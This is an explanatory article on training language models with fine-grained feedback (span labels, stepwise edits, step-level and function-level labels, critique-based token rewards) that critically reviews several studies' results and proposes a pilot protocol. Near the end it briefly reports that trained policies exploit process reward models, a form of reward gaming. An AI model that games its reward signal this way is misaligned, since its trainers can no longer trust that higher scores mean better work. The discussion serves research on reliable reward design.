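The choice of weights can counter this. Penalties alone favour short answers, and a fixed bonus for every true token favours padding. Li and colleagues instead balance penalties and bonuses within each answer by giving every false token −1 and dividing an equal positive total among the true factual tokens. With 4 false tokens and 100 true ones, each true token gets +0.04. An answer without false claims gets nothing from this rule, so the policy can't gain by adding safe facts. Across three benchmarks and two models, this weighting raised faithfulness to the source documents by an average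 of 3.1 points over the strongest alternative in each test.

An edit pairs the original answer with a corrected version. The two texts are identical up to the correction, so their log-ratios there cancel exactly in the DPO loss. Later sentences have the same words but a slightly different context, so their log-ratios cancel only approximately.

### Fine-Grained RLHF

The best-known early test is *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023), which calls its method Fine-Grained RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback). Annotators marked irrelevant or repetitive text and unsupported facts in a small model's answers, and listed any important information that was missing. Separate reward models learned to detect these faults. The relevance model gave a reward after each part of a sentence, the factuality model after each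 sentence, and the completeness model after the whole answer.

A side experiment on toxic text gives the clearest evidence about where to place rewards. An existing toxicity scorer graded text from GPT-2 either once at the end or after every sentence. When it graded every sentence, each reward was the change in toxicity that the sentence caused. These changes add up to the score for the whole text, apart from a constant, so the rewards in the two versions differed only in where they fell. Toxicity dropped from 0.192 to 0.130 with a single reward and to 0.081 with sentence rewards. Each version had its own tuned settings, which may explain part of the difference.

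The evidence from human labels was weaker. On 200 questions, annotators preferred the span-trained model's answers 30.5% of the time, preferred those of a model trained on comparisons 24.5% of the time, and rated the rest as ties. That is 61 wins against 49, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The span-trained model had a clearer lead on completeness, winning 19.5% of the time and losing 9.5%, but completeness was the only quality labelled for the whole answer.

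Wu and colleagues report that annotators took about six minutes per question, whether they compared four answers with one another or marked just one. They conclude that fine-grained feedback costs no more. Per answer, however, marking took about four times as long, although that time included writing a corrected version.

### Turning disliked passages into edits

*Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025) used annotators' marks to produce edits. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered demanding questions about reviews, news stories, Wikipedia pages and research papers. Annotators saw two answers to each question, highlighted passages they liked or disliked, ticked reasons from a list, and then chose the better answer.

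The dataset covers 277 annotated responses with 145 liked and 1,303 disliked passages, or 4.7 disliked passages per response. Llama then rewrote each response from left to right, making one edit per disliked passage and using the annotator's reasons. This produced a chain of versions for each response, and each new version formed a preference pair with the one before it.

The full protocol took 455 seconds on average per pair of responses, compared with 419 seconds for a plain comparison. The marks added only 9% to the time because annotators had to read two long answers closely either way. On 100 items that all annotators labelled, agreement on which answer was better was moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.47. Agreement on the exact passages and reasons was negligible.

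CH-Wang and colleagues trained Llama on different kinds of pairs and had people compare the resulting models. The table gives the models' ratings on the Elo scale, which comes from chess. A lead of 169 points means winning about 73% of comparisons.

| Training data | Pairs | Elo, human judges | Elo, AI judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1383 | 1355 |
| Imitation of fully edited answers | – | 1377 | 1353 |
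| Comparison pairs | 277 | 1465 | 1376 |
| Original and first edit | 277 | 1525 | 1435 |
| Original and fully edited answer | 277 | 1612 | 1617 |
| Stepwise edits, reduced to the same number | 277 | 1620 | 1602 |
| All stepwise edits | 1,303 | 1634 | 1629 |

In the human ratings, stepwise edits beat comparison pairs by 169 points, but the 95% interval runs from 4 to 247 points, equivalent to win rates of 51% to 81%. These ratings come from only 263 comparisons on 40 prompts, spread over seven models. The AI judge's 2,898 comparisons gave a larger lead of 253 points, with an interval of 207 to 291.

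The two models differed in more than label format. The stepwise model had nearly five times as many pairs, but this explains little, since a model trained on a random subset of 277 scored 1620. The edit-trained models also had an extra stage of imitation training on the fully edited answers, which didn't help by itself but may have made the later training more effective. The losses differed too, because the researchers used validation data to choose the best of four for each kind of pair. They chose DPO for the comparisons and a variant called APO-down for the edits. This gave every method a fair chance, but it means the results compare combinations of data and loss.

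The effect of the rewriting is harder to separate from the effect of the marks. Llama wrote the edits using the source document, the marked passages and the annotator's reasons. It might have improved many answers just because it was asked to revise them, and the study didn't test revision without human marks. The results therefore support training on guided revisions over training on comparisons, but they don't show how much the annotators' marks contributed.

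They also don't show that small steps are better than complete rewrites, because the 22-point difference between the two is well within the margin of error. Small steps also produce near-identical pairs, which are prone to likelihood displacement, and CH-Wang and colleagues saw DPO training on stepwise edits degenerate badly. A team that tries this method can start with one pair per response, the original and the fully edited version.

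### Labels on reasoning steps

In mathematics the natural unit is a step of the solution. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Step-KTO*, added a term for steps to the KTO loss. Write $h_i$ for the log-ratio of step $i$, and let $c_i$ be 1 if the step is correct and −1 if it is wrong. With all class weights equal to 1, the combined loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(1-\sigma\big(c_i\,\beta\,(h_i - z_{\text{step}})\big)\Big)\right].$$

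The first term uses the label on the final answer. The second applies the same S-shaped curve to each of the $n$ steps, with a separate reference point $z_{\text{step}}$. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the weight given to the steps.

A program checked the final answers, and a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, which could see a reference solution, judged the steps. After three rounds of training, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model solved 63.2% of MATH-500, a set of competition problems, compared with 60.6% when trained with KTO on final answers alone. With 500 problems, a gap of 2.6 points could be chance. The gap was larger on a 2023 competition, 47.5% against 35.0%, but that is a difference of five problems out of 40. The two 70-billion-parameter models also improved on MATH-500, by 0.6 and 1.0 points, so the direction is at least consistent.

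The step labels were also meant to make the reasoning sounder. Before training, another AI model found a flawed step in 27.3% of the solutions with a correct answer. Step-KTO reduced this share to 19.9% and ordinary KTO reduced it to 21.1%, so most of the improvement came from training on final answers.

### Labels on functions in code

Code allows more reliable labels, because a program can run each part. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* treats every function as a step. A strong code model splits a reference solution into functions and writes tests for each one. The model being trained then fills in the functions. To label a function, the pipeline replaces the original in the reference solution with the model's version and runs that function's tests, so errors in the model's other functions can't affect the result.

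The loss is the one above, except that functions without valid tests contribute nothing. The table compares it with whole-program training for Qwen2.5-Coder-3B-Instruct.

| Test | Before | DPO | KTO | KTO with function labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench Hard | 10.1% | 11.5% | 11.5% | 12.8% |
| LiveCodeBench | 10.0% | 11.2% | 11.6% | 12.7% |

The paper reports gains over KTO of 11.3% and 9.5%, but these are relative. The absolute gains are 1.3 and 1.1 percentage points, and the first appears to be two more problems solved out of 148. Function labels beat KTO on both tests in all three training runs, so the effect, though small, is probably real. On five other benchmarks, the average difference was at most 0.2 points.

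The labels were a good guide to which functions were faulty. When the researchers replaced the functions marked as wrong with reference versions, 74.9% of the failing programs passed. Replacing the same number of randomly chosen functions fixed 32.9%, and replacing functions marked as correct fixed 1.2%.

The modest gain may partly reflect how the loss combines its terms. Take a failing program with three correct functions and one faulty one, and set $\lambda = 1$, the paper's default. At the start of training, the whole-program term pushes every function down with a force of $\beta/4$. The function term pushes the correct ones up with a force of only $\beta/16$, because it averages over four functions. The correct functions are therefore still pushed down with a net force of $3\beta/16$, compared with $5\beta/16$ for the faulty one. Cancelling the downward push on the correct functions at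 that point would require $\lambda = 4$. The researchers found no improvement with $\lambda = 2$, so cancelling it completely may not be the best aim.

An AI judge was a poor substitute for the tests. GPT-5.4 mini predicted the test outcomes from the code and the tests. It agreed with 94.1% of the failures but only 52.2% of the passes, so it marked almost half of the correct functions as faulty. Training on its labels lowered the BigCodeBench Hard result by about a quarter, to below that of ordinary KTO. This imbalance is not visible in the overall agreement of 73.2%, so a team should check a judge's agreement on correct and faulty steps separately.

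### Written critiques mapped to passages

People often explain faults in words, as in a code review. *Text2Grad* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) turned such critiques into rewards for individual tokens. GPT-4o wrote a critique of each response, then used the critique to list the good and bad phrases. An 8-billion-parameter reward model learned to produce both the critique and the list. Each token in a good phrase got a reward of +1, each token in a bad phrase −1, and all others 0. PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, then trained the policy on these rewards.

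| Training | Summaries (overlap with human versions) | Code (average of four tests) | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.224 | 61.0 | 32.6 |
| PPO with one score per response | 0.262 | 62.5 | 32.4 |
| Text2Grad, phrases marked without prior reasoning | 0.275 | 59.2 | 28.6 |
| Text2Grad | 0.291 | 66.1 | 34.7 |

The full method did best on all three tasks. Without the reasoning that preceded the marks, it did worse than ordinary PPO on code and on AlpacaEval 2. Attaching the reward to specific parts of the text therefore helped only when the marks were good enough. Labelling about 70% of the tokens in the summaries instead of about 30% lowered the score to 0.196, because many of the extra labels fell on words such as "the" and "of".

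The reward model also missed most of the faults in general conversation. On UltraFeedback, it flagged only 22% of the tokens that GPT-4o had marked as bad, and only 46% of the tokens it flagged were ones GPT-4o had marked. Wang and colleagues argue that missed faults matter less than wrong marks, since a missed fault only leaves a token without a signal. This is true for a single update, but if the reward model always misses a certain kind of fault, training will never correct that fault.

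Other methods try to find the tokens responsible for a reward without any span labels. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026) compares the probabilities the policy assigns to the tokens in its response with and without the information that a particular checker used. The tokens whose probabilities change most get most of that checker's reward. In one database query with a single wrong column, this method placed the penalty mainly on the selected columns, while a standard method credited the entire query.

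### What local labels miss

When a response's fault is an omission, there is no passage to mark. Response B to the leap-year question, for example, is entirely true, and its only fault is that it is incomplete. A reward model that has to attach every criticism to a phrase may mark words that are fine as bad. In one of Text2Grad's own examples, the critique is that a summary leaves out a writer's fear of rejection, but the phrases marked for this are "first time author" and "finding a good editor", and deleting them wouldn't supply the missing information.

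Omissions are also common. In Fine-Grained RLHF, 75% of the answers lacked information from the source passages. A separate label for the whole response can cover omissions, and when Wu and colleagues removed their completeness reward, the answers became less complete and about 8% shorter. Edits can also help, because an annotator can mark where something is missing and the rewrite can add it.

Some faults depend on how the parts fit together. Two sentences can each be reasonable yet contradict each other, and a program can fail even when every function passes its tests. A model trained on function labels alone scored 10.0% on BigCodeBench Hard, no better than before training, while adding the whole-program label raised the score to 12.8%. Local labels should therefore supplement a label for the whole response. Cases where the two disagree are worth keeping, because most of the gain disappeared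 when the researchers left out the function labels that conflicted with the program's result.

Annotators in the span-edit study had negligible agreement on which passages to mark. This may be a more basic problem, since training on labels that nobody else would give seems pointless. CH-Wang and colleagues reply that the annotators weren't asked to mark everything, so an unmarked passage doesn't mean approval. This is plausible but untested. Agreement is also higher on coarser units. In Fine-Grained RLHF, exact boundaries rarely matched, but for 83% of sentence parts two annotators agreed on whether there was a relevance error, and for 92% of sentences they agreed on whether there was a factual error.

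Step labels can also penalise valid reasoning. A standard proof that the square root of 2 is irrational begins with the false assumption that it is a fraction. A model may also write a wrong step and then correctly abandon it for another approach. A judge that compares each step with a reference solution may reject a sound but unfamiliar method. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that in some tasks it is unclear what makes an intermediate step correct.

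One remedy is to judge a step by what follows from it. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment, describes a method that samples several continuations from a point in the solution and counts how many reach the right answer. If six of eight continuations succeed from just before a step and only two of eight from just after it, the step probably did harm. An unusual step still gets credit if the model can finish the solution from there. The method needs many extra samples, and it will undervalue a good idea that the model can't complete.

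Models that score reasoning steps also make the opposite mistake, often giving high scores to plausible but wrong steps, according to *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026). One cause is that even a failed solution usually contains many correct steps before its first serious error, so most of the training labels are positive. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) trains such models without step labels and reports that policies still exploit them, but less often. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) reports trying many ways to divide and reward reasoning steps, including AI judges and fixed rules, without finding one that worked.

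### A pilot for span labels

A pilot on about 60 responses can show whether marks find real faults, before a team pays for a full dataset.

1. Have three people mark each response independently, and record how long they take. Convert the marks to whole sentences before calculating agreement, and correct for chance. Two people who each mark a random 20% of the sentences will agree on 68% of them.
2. Show each annotator the passages that only the others marked, mixed with some that nobody marked, and ask which contain a fault. If annotators accept most of the others' marks and few of the unmarked passages, the low agreement came from omissions. If they accept both at the same rate, the marks are mostly noise.
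3. Repair only the marked passages in one copy of each response and the same number of randomly chosen passages in another. New annotators then compare the two copies without knowing which is which. They should also say whether the first copy still has a serious fault, which shows how much the local labels miss.
4. If the marks pass these checks, collect a larger set and train three policies with the same starting model and the same choice of losses. Use comparisons for one, edits guided by the marks for another, and edits that the model made without seeing any marks for the third. At the speeds in the span-edit study, 100 hours would pay for about 860 comparisons or 790 fully marked pairs.
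5. Compare the policies on several hundred new prompts, and count omissions and serious errors as well as wins. If the policies trained on guided and unguided edits do equally well, the team can keep the rewriting and stop paying for the marks.
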